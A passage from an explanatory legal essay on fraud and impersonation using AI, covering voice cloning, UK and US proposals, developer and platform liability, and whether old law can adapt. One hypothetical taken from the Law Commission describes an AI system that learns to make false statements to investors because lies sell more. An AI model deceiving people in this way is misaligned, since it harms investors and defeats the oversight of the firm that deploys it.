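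Fisher did find a gap in who counts as a victim. People whose identities have been stolen are not recognised as victims of fraud unless they lose money (Rozenberg, 2026). If a fraudster uses Helen's cloned voice to borrow £8,000 from a lender, the fraud is against the lender. Helen may spend months clearing her credit record, but the police would not regard her as a victim.

Mike Haley, who runs the fraud-prevention organisation Cifas, told a UK Parliament committee that 68% of the roughly 409,000 cases its members had reported in a year involved identity fraud. He said the loss usually fell on a business, such as a card issuer or an insurer, though the person imitated suffered too.

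Fisher therefore proposes a new offence of identity-based impersonation. He describes identity theft as taking "something deeply personal, the essence of who a person is", so the taking itself is wrong, whether or not money is involved. In the loan case, the offence would add a second charge and officially recognise the wrong done to Helen. It could matter more where there is no fraud to charge, for example if someone uses her cloned voice to send her friends embarrassing messages.

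The offence would be a summary one, so magistrates would try it without a jury and could impose only a short sentence. That makes prosecution cheaper and quicker, but it is slightly at odds with Fisher's wish to have the violation taken seriously.

It is harder to decide which imitations the offence should exclude. If prosecutors don't have to prove an attempt to get money, the law needs another requirement to protect impressionists, undercover reporters and friends doing imitations at a birthday party. Requiring an intention to deceive would protect impressionists but not reporters. Parliament could also require an intention to cause harm, or allow a defence of reasonable excuse, but each addition would give defendants more to dispute, as happened at Kramer's trial.

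Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for fraud, said in July that the recommendations "cut across the responsibilities of multiple departments, agencies and sectors" and that ministers would respond in due course. Osborne Clarke's *Bribery, fraud and anti-money laundering* (2026) reported that they had still not done so at the end of that month. By early December ministers had included another of Fisher's ideas, rewards for whistleblowers, in a consultation, but had apparently not said whether they would create the impersonation offence.

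### An American rule and two bills

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection regulator, has had a civil rule against some impersonation since April 2024. The rule forbids anyone in commerce to pose as a government body, a business or an officer of either, or to falsely claim a connection with them. The FTC can sue for refunds and for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. It does not have to prove intent to defraud, but to obtain penalties it must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful.

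A caller who claims to be from Helen's bank breaks this rule whether or not he uses AI, but one who claims to be her grandson does not, because the rule covers only the impersonation of governments and businesses. The FTC proposed in 2024 to extend it to the impersonation of individuals, but apparently has not done so. The rule also would not have covered Kramer's call, because it was political, not commercial.

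Members of Congress have proposed two main changes to the criminal law. The first, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act (November 2025), would add AI to the definitions of mail and wire fraud and allow fines of up to $1 million for both, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025). The usual maximum fine for an individual is $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. The maximum fine for knowingly using AI to defraud a financial institution would double to $2 million.

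The bill's new definitions would add little, because wire fraud already covers any important lie told over a wire to get money. To get the higher penalties, prosecutors would have to prove that the fraudster used AI, which can be hard when the only evidence is an elderly victim's memory of a phone call. The bill would also make it a crime to impersonate federal officials with deepfakes. This overlaps heavily with the existing crime of false personation, though it might also cover someone who publishes a fake video of an official without acting in the official's role.

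The second bill would create a new offence. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), the prosecution would have to prove that the defendant:

1. posed as a real or imaginary person, meaning to be taken as genuine;
2. did so in a computer-made image or recording that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one; and
3. intended to defraud somebody of "money, paper, document, or thing of value".

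The maximum sentence would be three years. That figure and the wording about money and documents match the old offence of posing as a federal officer. In effect, the drafters have extended that offence to posing as anyone else, but only where the fake is realistic and there is an intent to defraud.

Anyone who clones a voice and calls Helen for bail money is already committing wire fraud, which has a maximum sentence almost seven times as long as the new offence would. The bill therefore seems to leave little unaddressed by existing law to fix, although Rep. Vern Buchanan, who sponsors it in the House, says that it "closes this gap". The new offence would also be harder to prove in one respect. A crude clone that fools a frightened grandmother might not fool a reasonable person, which would matter under the bill but not under the wire fraud law.

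The bill's civil and international provisions would change more. The FTC could act against people who imitate private individuals to defraud, which its current rule does not allow. The new crime would apply outside the United States, whereas courts have disagreed about how far the wire fraud law applies to schemes run mainly from abroad. The FTC would also have to list the ten foreign countries where most of these frauds against Americans originate, and could make enforcement agreements with them. Another bill in Congress, S. 3495, would also forbid copying anyone's voice or image with intent to defraud.

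Neither of the two main bills appears to have become law. The Senate referred the AI Fraud Accountability Act to a committee in March 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it in August.

### How far free speech protects a fake

Most offences in both bills require an intent to defraud, partly because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Xavier Alvarez, a member of a local California water board, had falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a federal statute. The Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to three.

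The six judges gave two sets of reasons. Four held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false, and that the government could have answered the lie by publishing a list of real medal holders. They said the state can still punish lies told to obtain money or some other advantage, and can ban impersonating officials to protect the working of government. The other two applied a less demanding test, but also thought it important that the statute did not require any harm. The next year, Congress passed a new version that covers only people who lie about medals to get money, property or another tangible benefit.

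A fraudster who clones the grandson's voice therefore has no serious free-speech defence. The AI Fraud Accountability Act's clause protecting parody and journalism is largely unnecessary, because parodists don't normally try to defraud anyone. Laws against imitation raise free-speech problems when they don't require a link to money.

In 2024, California passed Assembly Bill 2839, which banned people from distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates around an election if they acted with malice, meaning they knew it was false or did not care. Parody was allowed only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice made fun of her, challenged the law. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes could endanger elections, but thought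 the law restricted far more speech than necessary because critics could expose a fake by answering it. The label required on Kohls's video would have filled the screen. Mendez also struck down a companion law on platforms because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects them.

That ruling is a problem for part of the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, whose exception for satire applies only if the content includes "clear disclosure that it is not authentic". A comedian who posted an unlabelled deepfake of Rubio might therefore face prosecution under the offence about federal officials, and could cite both *Alvarez* and Mendez's ruling in their defence.

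Kohls and Kramer both cloned a politician's voice during an election, but Kohls presented his video as a parody, while Kramer hid who was calling and wanted listeners to think that Biden was speaking to them. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law confined to such messages would probably survive a constitutional challenge. It would cover the false claim that people who vote in January cannot vote in November, but not the opinion that voting in January helps the Republicans, even if that opinion were delivered in a cloned voice.

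### Few fraudsters reach court

Changing the definition of fraud makes no difference to fraudsters who are never caught. Fisher found that the criminal justice system resolves only one reported fraud in 100. New Law Journal's *Fisher review urges tough action on digital fraud* (2026) reports that victims wait 18 months on average for a charging decision, and that offenders often live abroad, beyond the reach of British police. Fisher estimates that there were 4.1 million fraud offences in the year to June 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons. Much of this fraud is not very sophisticated.

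These figures weaken the case for longer sentences, including Fisher's proposal to double the maximum for serious fraud to 20 years. If a convicted fraudster serves five years and the chance of conviction is 1%, the expected punishment for one fraud is about 18 days in prison. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction raises that to about 37 days, but criminologists generally find that people respond more to the risk of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

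The calculation is too simple for professionals, who may commit hundreds of frauds. The risks of being caught for each fraud are not independent, because they depend on who commits it. If they were independent, a person who committed 100 frauds at a 1% risk each would have a 63% chance of being caught at least once. A gang working from a compound in another country may run almost no risk on any of its calls, while a careless amateur in Leeds runs a substantial one, so longer sentences would mostly affect the amateur.

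AI probably makes this worse. Lieu's page reports an FBI warning that generative AI reduces the time and effort criminals need to deceive people. One person can now make calls in many voices other than their own, so even a witness who remembers the voice perfectly cannot help the police identify the caller. Fisher's report adds that new technologies make the proceeds easier to launder.

The British government now puts much of its effort into disrupting fraud. In a speech on 3 December, *Economic Crime Plan launched* (Hanson, 2026), the minister described agreements with Nigeria, Vietnam, Cambodia and Ghana, and the closure of scam centres in Cambodia. He also said that data shared with technology companies had led to the removal of 50,000 fraudulent accounts. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* adds a plan to explore more civil penalties by early 2029. Closing an account is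 a poor substitute for a conviction, because a fraudster can replace the account in minutes, but a company can close it without knowing whose voice was on the telephone or which country the caller was in.

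## Are the makers of AI tools liable when others use them to deceive?

When a fraudster is abroad, unknown or penniless, the victim may seek compensation from the company whose software the fraudster used. Like a bank, that company is usually easy to find and able to pay, and it might have been able to stop the fraud, for instance by checking that a person whose voice was cloned had agreed to it. Social media companies that carried a fraudster's adverts are attractive defendants for the same reasons. But unlike Air Canada, these companies usually had no dealings with the victim over the lie, and somebody else decided to tell it.

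### A stranger's crime

English law does not usually make one person liable for harm that another person deliberately causes. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a company left an empty cinema unguarded, and vandals started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable to the neighbours, because it had no reason to know that vandals were lighting fires there. Lord Goff described some exceptions. A defendant may be liable if it assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant, or if it carelessly created a source of danger that strangers could foreseeably set off.

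The UKJT's legal statement takes a similar approach to AI. According to Freshfields, the taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some people misuse knives, but is not generally liable when a criminal injures someone with one, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation.

The taskforce therefore thinks that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two exceptions, where the AI was "obviously dangerous" or where the firm had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the firm to be liable. A firm that uses safeguards to control an obvious danger is in a better position than one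 that ignores it.

Suppose the man who imitates Helen's grandson asks a general-purpose chatbot to write his script, then produces the voice with a cloning service that accepts any recording. The chatbot's developer is almost certainly not liable, since most people who ask for a few lines of worried conversation would use them harmlessly. The cloning service is closer to the exceptions because it copies a particular person's voice, which is what an impostor needs, and could easily ask for proof of consent. However, audiobook publishers and people who are losing their own voices also use such services, so a court might hesitate to call one obviously dangerous.

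Helen has a further problem because she lost only money. English courts generally allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss only if the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant, as in *Hedley Byrne*. Helen had never heard of the cloning service, and she may not be able to identify it, since a phone call leaves little evidence of which software produced the voice. The taskforce's exceptions are therefore more likely to help someone physically injured by misused AI than a victim of fraud.

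The comparison with a knife also becomes less apt as AI agents do more of the work. A fraudster might tell an agent only to get money out of pensioners, and leave it to choose Helen, find a recording of her grandson and make the call. The taskforce thinks developers are much more likely to be liable for what AI does autonomously than for what criminals do with it, and this case has elements of both. Although the agent, unlike a knife, chose the victim, a court would probably still call this misuse because the fraudster chose to commit a fraud.

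### What a criminal supplier must know

Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article for use in fraud, and an "article" can be a computer program. The maximum sentence is ten years. The prosecution must prove that the defendant either knew the article was designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intended someone to use it for fraud.

A supplier who only suspects that some customers are criminals has neither state of mind. In this respect, section 7 is harder to prove than fraud by false representation, where it is enough that the defendant knew a statement *might* be untrue.

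The offence of supplying articles for use in fraud works well against people who build tools for criminals. Tejay Fletcher ran iSpoof, a website that let callers display the telephone number of a bank or another trusted organisation. In 2023 a London judge sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for this offence and others. Someone who sold a voice cloner to criminals in the same way could expect similar treatment.

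A company that sells voice cloning to audiobook publishers is in a different position, even if it knows that a few of its customers are fraudsters, because its software is not designed for fraud and it does not want anyone to commit fraud. If the police warn the company about a particular customer and it keeps serving him, prosecutors could use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which covers anyone who does an act capable of helping a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help.

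### Two tools for writing reviews

Authorities in the United States and China have reached opposite results over AI tools that write fake product reviews. Rytr, an American company, sells an AI writing assistant that could produce a detailed, genuine-sounding review from very little input. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports the FTC's allegations that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's "likely only use" was to help them post fake ones.

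Rytr settled with the FTC, whose order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

A year later Ferguson was chairman. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), he and Mark Meador, another Republican, were the only members left on the five-seat commission. They set the order aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's agreement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* notes that this was the FTC's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for it to look for orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

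Ferguson and Meador did not reject the idea that a supplier can be liable for other people's deception. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they accepted that it can apply in at least three situations:

1. The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which the sellers use on consumers.
2. The product is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive.

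The two commissioners thought the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them. It did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material. The feature had an honest use, giving a real customer a first draft to edit. Although Rytr's records showed that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews, the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them. The commissioners also rejected a second charge, that the service was unfair, because the complaint had not shown a likely injury to consumers or weighed it against the tool's benefits.

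Ferguson argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers or smartphones. The comparison is weak because a pencil does not compose the review, and its manufacturer cannot see how many reviews each customer writes. Somebody who asks for thousands of reviews is unlikely to have bought thousands of products, which is some reason to suspect deception. The objection about publication is much stronger, because the FTC could have looked for the reviews online before it accused Rytr. No judge has considered either argument, because Rytr agreed to the order and later to its removal.

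*AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, China Daily, May 2026) describes a Chinese case about an AI tool that wrote recommendations and travel guides in the style of one well-known social media platform. Two companies ran the tool, sold memberships for 40 to 168 yuan, and encouraged users to publish the results on that platform. The platform's operator sued, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered the companies to pay it 100,000 yuan (about $14,700).

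The companies argued that their tool was neutral. Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge at the court, answered that a neutral technology can still have a non-neutral application, depending on where and how it is used and whom it targets. The court also considered whether the tool encouraged people to publish posts not based on real experiences, and whether its owners sought a profit.

| | Rytr | The Hangzhou tool |
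|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General writing assistant with a feature for reviews | Writing posts to publish on one particular platform |
| Who brought the case | A consumer regulator | The platform |
| Legal basis | Deceptive and unfair practices | Unfair competition |
| Harm alleged | Shoppers might believe fake reviews | Fake posts damaged a business built on genuine ones |
| Result | A ban, set aside after a year | Compensation of 100,000 yuan |

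The product's purpose probably matters most. A company that designs a tool for one platform, and urges users to post there, can hardly claim it didn't know what they would do with the text. On those facts, even Ferguson and Meador might have found that it had reason to know. The legal basis also helped, because the Chinese platform complained of damage to its own business and no shopper had to come forward to show a loss. An American platform flooded with fake reviews might likewise make a better claimant than the people who read them.

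In February 2024 the FTC also proposed extending its rule against impersonating businesses and governments to companies that provide goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that customers will use them to do this. Under the proposal, a cloning service could have faced penalties if it ignored repeated complaints that customers were using it to impersonate bank employees. The FTC has apparently not adopted the proposal. Ferguson and Meador accepted that existing law includes the same standard of knowledge, so the extension would mainly make it easier for the FTC to obtain penalties and refunds.

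Minnesota law goes further against another kind of tool, allowing the state to fine technology companies that enable people to create AI-generated nude images of real people. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A similar law for voice cloning would be harder to write, because a cloned voice is often harmless until somebody uses it to deceive someone.

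### Does section 230 protect what an AI writes?

An American who sues an online company over a scam usually has to contend with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating the company as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a fraudster writes a false advert and posts it on Facebook, the victim generally cannot sue Meta, Facebook's owner, as if Meta had written it. But a company loses this protection for content it helped to create or develop.

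On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, applied this distinction to two similar frauds. In both, fraudsters used adverts on Facebook and Instagram to draw people into WhatsApp groups, and then persuaded them to buy shares in a small Chinese company. The share price then collapsed.

In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), financial advisers sued Meta after fraudsters used their names and faces in adverts. They argued that Meta had helped to develop the adverts by promoting them with its algorithms. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case, reasoning that the fraudsters alone had decided what the adverts would say and that Meta had only provided neutral tools for spreading them. He allowed the advisers to file a new complaint.

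In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors who had lost money alleged that Meta's own AI had written some of the false statements. Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool generates new text and images from an advertiser's idea. A Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an advert about earning 10% a week. The tool produced text the journalist had not written, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and the promise of a "proven system". Judge Seeborg held that such language was Meta's creation, even though the tool would not have produced it without a prompt, so section 230 would not protect Meta if the investors could prove their allegations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

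This reasoning fits poorly with the FTC's treatment of Rytr. If the text that Meta's AI writes for a fraudster is Meta's own creation, the reviews that Rytr's AI wrote were presumably Rytr's. Rytr would then have supplied its customers with the material itself, which is close to the first situation on the FTC's list.

The investors also had to show that Meta knew about the fraud, because they accused it of aiding and abetting. The fraudsters had run at least 86 versions of adverts featuring Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. In one, she appeared to offer free tips that would earn more in a day than the American stock market earns in an average year. Seeborg thought the adverts were so absurd that, since they had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud. Meta replied that software did most of the reviewing. Seeborg answered that Meta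 had chosen to use the software and could not use it as a reason to claim ignorance.

Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that Meta lacked specific knowledge of these adverts, and that the ruling penalises a company for reviewing adverts automatically rather than not at all. She also asks how investors could reasonably have relied on such obviously ridiculous adverts. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge gave too little attention to when a machine "knows" something.

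These are strong objections to a finding of *actual* knowledge. A company that screens millions of adverts by software is not necessarily avoiding knowledge of what they say, unlike a manager who chooses not to read the transcripts. A company with a poor filter is better described as careless than as knowing, and Seeborg also let the investors' negligence claim continue.

On 11 June, however, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under a federal statute that bars many class actions brought under state law over false statements about securities. Goldman explains that the investors had overcome section 230 by insisting that Meta itself made the false statements, but this argument also made their case look more like a securities claim. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. The statute would not bar a claim by someone tricked by an AI-written advert into paying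 for a laptop that did not exist.

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether section 230 covers text that an AI composes. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises companies that the more original a feature's output is, the more likely they are to lose protection. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Delaware judge in July let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot, relying at this early stage on ordinary defamation precedents.

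The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has made section 230 less useful to companies in another way. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, decided on 10 August 2026, it refused to hear Meta's appeals against early rulings that had denied the company section 230 protection. A company that loses this argument at the start will now usually have to go through the rest of the case before it can appeal, and may prefer to settle.

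In the fake Biden robocall, a human wrote every word, but voice-cloning software produced the voice that falsely suggested Biden was speaking. A court that followed *Bouck* could treat that voice as partly the software company's creation, while the company would compare its product to the neutral tools in *Suddeth*. Even if the company lost that argument, the victim would still have to prove that it was negligent or knowingly helped with the fraud.

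### A proposed offence for platforms

Britain has no equivalent of section 230 for fraud. When the UK Parliament was considering the Online Safety Bill, a witness told it that platforms have immunity for what users post only until they learn that it is fraudulent. The witness said that platforms that then do nothing can in principle be liable for the offence, but that nobody had ever enforced this.

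Since September 2025, large organisations have also been criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud for their benefit, unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. The offence does not apply to a social network that earns money from a fraudster's advert, because the fraudster is a customer and not an associate. Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud* reports that Jonathan Fisher KC regards this as a loophole. His report on fraud recommends a new offence, under which online platforms could face unlimited fines if they fail to prevent fraud by their users.

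Lawyers at Simmons & Simmons suggest that ministers may see no need for it. The Online Safety Act 2023 already requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of fraud in what users post, and similar duties for paid adverts take effect next year. Ofcom, the regulator, can impose very large fines. Solicitors Journal argues, however, that the Act regulates content and does not make it a crime for a company to let fraud spread.

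That is true, but it is not clear what a criminal offence would add. A company cannot go to prison, so the main penalty would still be a fine, and a prosecutor would have to meet a higher standard of proof than Ofcom. A conviction would carry more disgrace, which might matter to a company that treats regulatory fines as a business cost. It would be sensible to see first whether Ofcom enforces the duties on adverts, since platforms profit most directly from fraud through adverts.

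Many makers of AI tools would also fall outside the offence. It would apply to "user-to-user" services, where people can see what other users post or share. A website that clones a voice and lets the customer download the recording is probably not such a service. Pinsent Masons' *Review urges UK government to reform disclosure and fraud offences* reports that Fisher also proposes civil penalties for consumers who knowingly buy fraud-enabling products online. The sellers would still be subject to section 7, with its demanding test of knowledge or intention.

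## Do harms from AI need new law, or can old law be adapted?

When an old rule does not cover a case of AI deception, judges can reinterpret the rule or legislators can write a new one. Lawyers debated much the same choice about the internet in the 1990s, and people on both sides of the AI debate still draw on those arguments.

### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, an American appeal judge, made the best-known case for adaptation in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Courts decide many cases about horse sales, injuries from horse kicks, and veterinary care for horses. A student who read only those cases would learn little about contract or negligence, and Easterbrook thought a "law of cyberspace" would be just as shallow. He advised lawyers to develop sound general rules and apply them to computers.

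He doubted that lawyers understood computers well enough to do anything more ambitious. Lawyers had not yet settled how copyright applied to photocopiers, and he expected his own knowledge of networks to be out of date in five years, "if not five months". He added that legislators often make mistakes, especially when a technology is changing quickly.

Easterbrook also anticipated the argument that computers make wrongdoing cheap. He wrote that cheaper copying might justify hiring more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". Voice cloning is a good example, since it makes posing as somebody's grandson cheaper, but doing so to get money was already fraud.

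His alternative to legislation is less helpful for deception by AI. He wanted clear property rights and standard terms so that people could bargain for good arrangements. Publishers and readers can do that, but nobody bargains with a fraudster, and few customers can negotiate with an airline about its chatbot.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who heard Easterbrook speak, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the way a place or a computer system is built. Legal rules often depend on architecture without mentioning it. Shops can obey a ban on selling pornography to children because their staff can see who is a child, but website operators in the 1990s could not see this, so the same ban stopped working online.

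Lessig's argument also applies to voices. For most of history, people could check who was speaking by listening. This safeguard was never part of fraud law, but it prevented many frauds that the police would never have solved.

Lessig answered the point about cost with the example of junk email. A list of ten million addresses cost $100, so a sender could profit from very few replies. Volunteers fought back with blacklists, one of which included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for running its mail system too openly. Hewlett-Packard used that list, so the company stopped receiving MIT's messages, and MIT planned to block Hewlett-Packard's in return. Lessig thought a law that raised senders' costs, for instance by making them label their messages, would be simpler and fairer.

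The example shows that a fall in cost can justify a new law, but not that the law will work. Congress regulated commercial email in 2003, but filters have probably done more than the statute to keep junk out of inboxes. Lessig himself warned that rules about architecture can reach too far. A digital certificate that proves a user's age might also reveal their name and citizenship. Requiring every caller to prove their identity would stop some voice cloners but also expose whistleblowers.

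### Can English law cope?

The UKJT's legal statement of July 2026 is the closest modern equivalent of Easterbrook's essay. The taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the draft, in which the taskforce said that truly new legal problems are rare and that most cases involve settled principles applied to new facts. For example, a radiologist owes a patient the same duty of care whether or not software helps to read the scan.

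The taskforce's job is to promote English law, so it is not a neutral judge of it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the suggestion that the statement could attract AI contracts and disputes to England. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be". The statement can therefore show that a court could decide a case, but not that the result would be fair. In a passage that Freshfields quotes, the taskforce says that if nobody was at fault and no product liability rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". A customer misled by a carefully tested chatbot might then have to bear the loss.

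Lavy accepts that the law may have a gap where a firm used AI reasonably but somebody was still harmed. He also accepts that causation can be hard to prove, but considers that problem more theoretical than real because judges have solved similar ones. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers with cancer caused by asbestos could not prove which employer had exposed them to the fatal fibres. The House of Lords allowed them to claim against any employer that had carelessly increased the risk.

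A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied that precedent outside personal injury, so it is of limited use to a claimant who was deceived. She seldom needs it, though, because she has to show why she believed the chatbot, not why it said what it did. How the model works matters mainly in deciding whether the firm was careless. A&O Shearman reports that if it does affect causation, a court may treat the claimant's evidence more generously when the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty.

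The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, is less confident than the taskforce. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns to make false statements because they sell more investments, and no employee reads what it sends. Misleading investors is a crime under the Financial Services Act 2012 only if the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, so perhaps nobody has committed an offence.

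The commission does not assume that every such gap needs filling, because the law leaves many kinds of harm unpunished and uncompensated. It says legislators should ask whether a gap is unsatisfactory given the purpose of the liability. In the investment example, there is little reason to punish a company that took proper care, but no good reason to let it keep the money. Existing law already goes part of the way, since a buyer can often undo a contract they entered because of an innocent misstatement, as Lord Bramwell explained in *Derry v Peek*. The investors would lack a remedy mainly if they had bought from somebody else, waited too long, or the company had spent the money.

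The sharpest criticism comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that commissioned a legal analysis from the law firm AWO. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes the four imaginary cases it tested:

- A wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse.
- A personal assistant makes purchases and investments that are bad for its user.
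- A legal assistant gives wrong advice about a claim for housing or benefits.
- A companion chatbot gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant.

The institute struggled to find an effective legal remedy in any of them. Data protection law entitles a user to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in their case. It is also unclear how much care a developer must take to prevent false answers.

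Smakman wrote before the taskforce published its draft, but the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The taskforce would probably say that the firm behind the legal assistant can owe its users a duty of care. Smakman's main objection is that an ordinary user could not get the evidence to prove a breach. Both can be right, because the law can impose a duty that users have little chance of enforcing.

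### Four gaps in the law of deception

The history of English law gives some idea of how long it takes to fill a gap, and who does it.

*Lies told to machines.* A judge said in 1903 that to deceive is to induce a man to believe something false. On that view, the deception offences in the Theft Act 1968 did not cover a lie typed into a computer. Prosecutors could charge someone with theft for tricking a cash machine into giving out money, but not for tricking a machine into providing a service, because nothing had been stolen. The Law Commission thought a special provision on machines unnecessary, but the government included one in the *Fraud Act 2006*. Under section 2(5), a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system that responds "with or without human intervention". The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

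In the mid-1980s Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used an engineer's password to enter Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom, and got into Prince Philip's mailbox. No offence of hacking existed, so prosecutors charged them with forgery, arguing that the two men had made a "false instrument" out of the electronic signals that carried the password. In *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), the House of Lords held that the password had not been "recorded or stored", as the forgery statute required, because the system kept it only for the moment it took to check it. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

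The defendants in *R v Preddy* (1996) had lied on mortgage applications, and prosecutors charged them with obtaining property "belonging to another" by deception. The House of Lords quashed the convictions because of the old rule that money in a bank account is a debt the bank owes its customer. When a lender transfers £50,000 to a borrower, the lender's bank owes the lender less and the borrower's bank owes the borrower more. The borrower therefore gains a new right to be paid by their own bank, and that right never belonged to the lender. Within months, Parliament created a new offence of obtaining a money transfer by deception.

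After *Derry v Peek*, Parliament soon protected investors who relied on company prospectuses, but other victims of careless statements had to wait until the courts decided *Hedley Byrne*.

| Gap | When it appeared | What closed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told to machines | January 1969, when the Theft Act came into force | Fraud Act, January 2007 | 38 years |
| Hacking | April 1988, when the Lords ruled | Computer Misuse Act, August 1990 | 2 years and 4 months |
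| Bank transfers | July 1996, when the Lords ruled | Theft (Amendment) Act, December 1996 | 5 months |
| Careless statements | 1889, when the Lords ruled | *Hedley Byrne*, decided in 1963 and reported in 1964 | 74 years, or 1 year for prospectuses |

Parliament acted quickly when a court let obvious wrongdoers go free, and slowly when prosecutors could use another charge. Judges took longest. They can be bolder in civil cases than in criminal ones, because it is unfair to punish people for conduct that was not clearly a crime at the time. In 2007, a High Court judge held in *Renault v Fleetpro*, without needing a statute, that a person can commit the civil wrong of deceit by lying to a computer that processes orders. But judges can adapt the law only when someone brings a suitable case.

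The episodes also suggest that general rules last longer than specific ones. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006* records that the offence Parliament created after *Preddy* lasted ten years before the Fraud Act replaced it. The Fraud Act is written in much broader terms, and it covers voice clones, which its drafters did not foresee. This supports Easterbrook's preference for general rules, but Parliament wrote these rules, which shows that a legislature can pass a new law without making it specific to AI.

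These precedents are less encouraging for cases like the Law Commission's investment company. In the criminal cases, the defendants had plainly done wrong, and only a technical element of the offence was missing, such as a human listener or a piece of property. Parliament could remove that element without punishing anyone innocent. When an AI system misleads people by itself, the missing element may be the guilty mind. Section 2(5) doesn't help, because it covers lies told *to* machines and still requires a person who knows that the statement is or might be false. If Parliament removed that requirement too, it would be punishing people who had not been dishonest for fraud.

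### Scale and skill

Some writers think AI makes deception different in kind because it lets one person deceive so many people so well. Collins (2026), in *The industrialisation of fraud*, argues that fraud is now built into the digital economy and that lawyers cannot understand it without studying that economy. Her main example is iSpoof, a website that let callers pose as banks. Its users stole an estimated £43 million in Britain and £100 million worldwide, and one victim lost £2 million.

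Yet the existing offences were adequate to convict Tejay Fletcher, who ran iSpoof, even though scale made his crime worse. The Court of Appeal took account of the scale when it considered his sentence, noting that he had helped criminals reach far more people than older methods could. Collins does not dispute the core of the offence, which is dishonest conduct intended to bring a gain or cause a loss.

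The best evidence about AI's skill at persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more for fraud, because people gave away money instead of just reporting a change of opinion.

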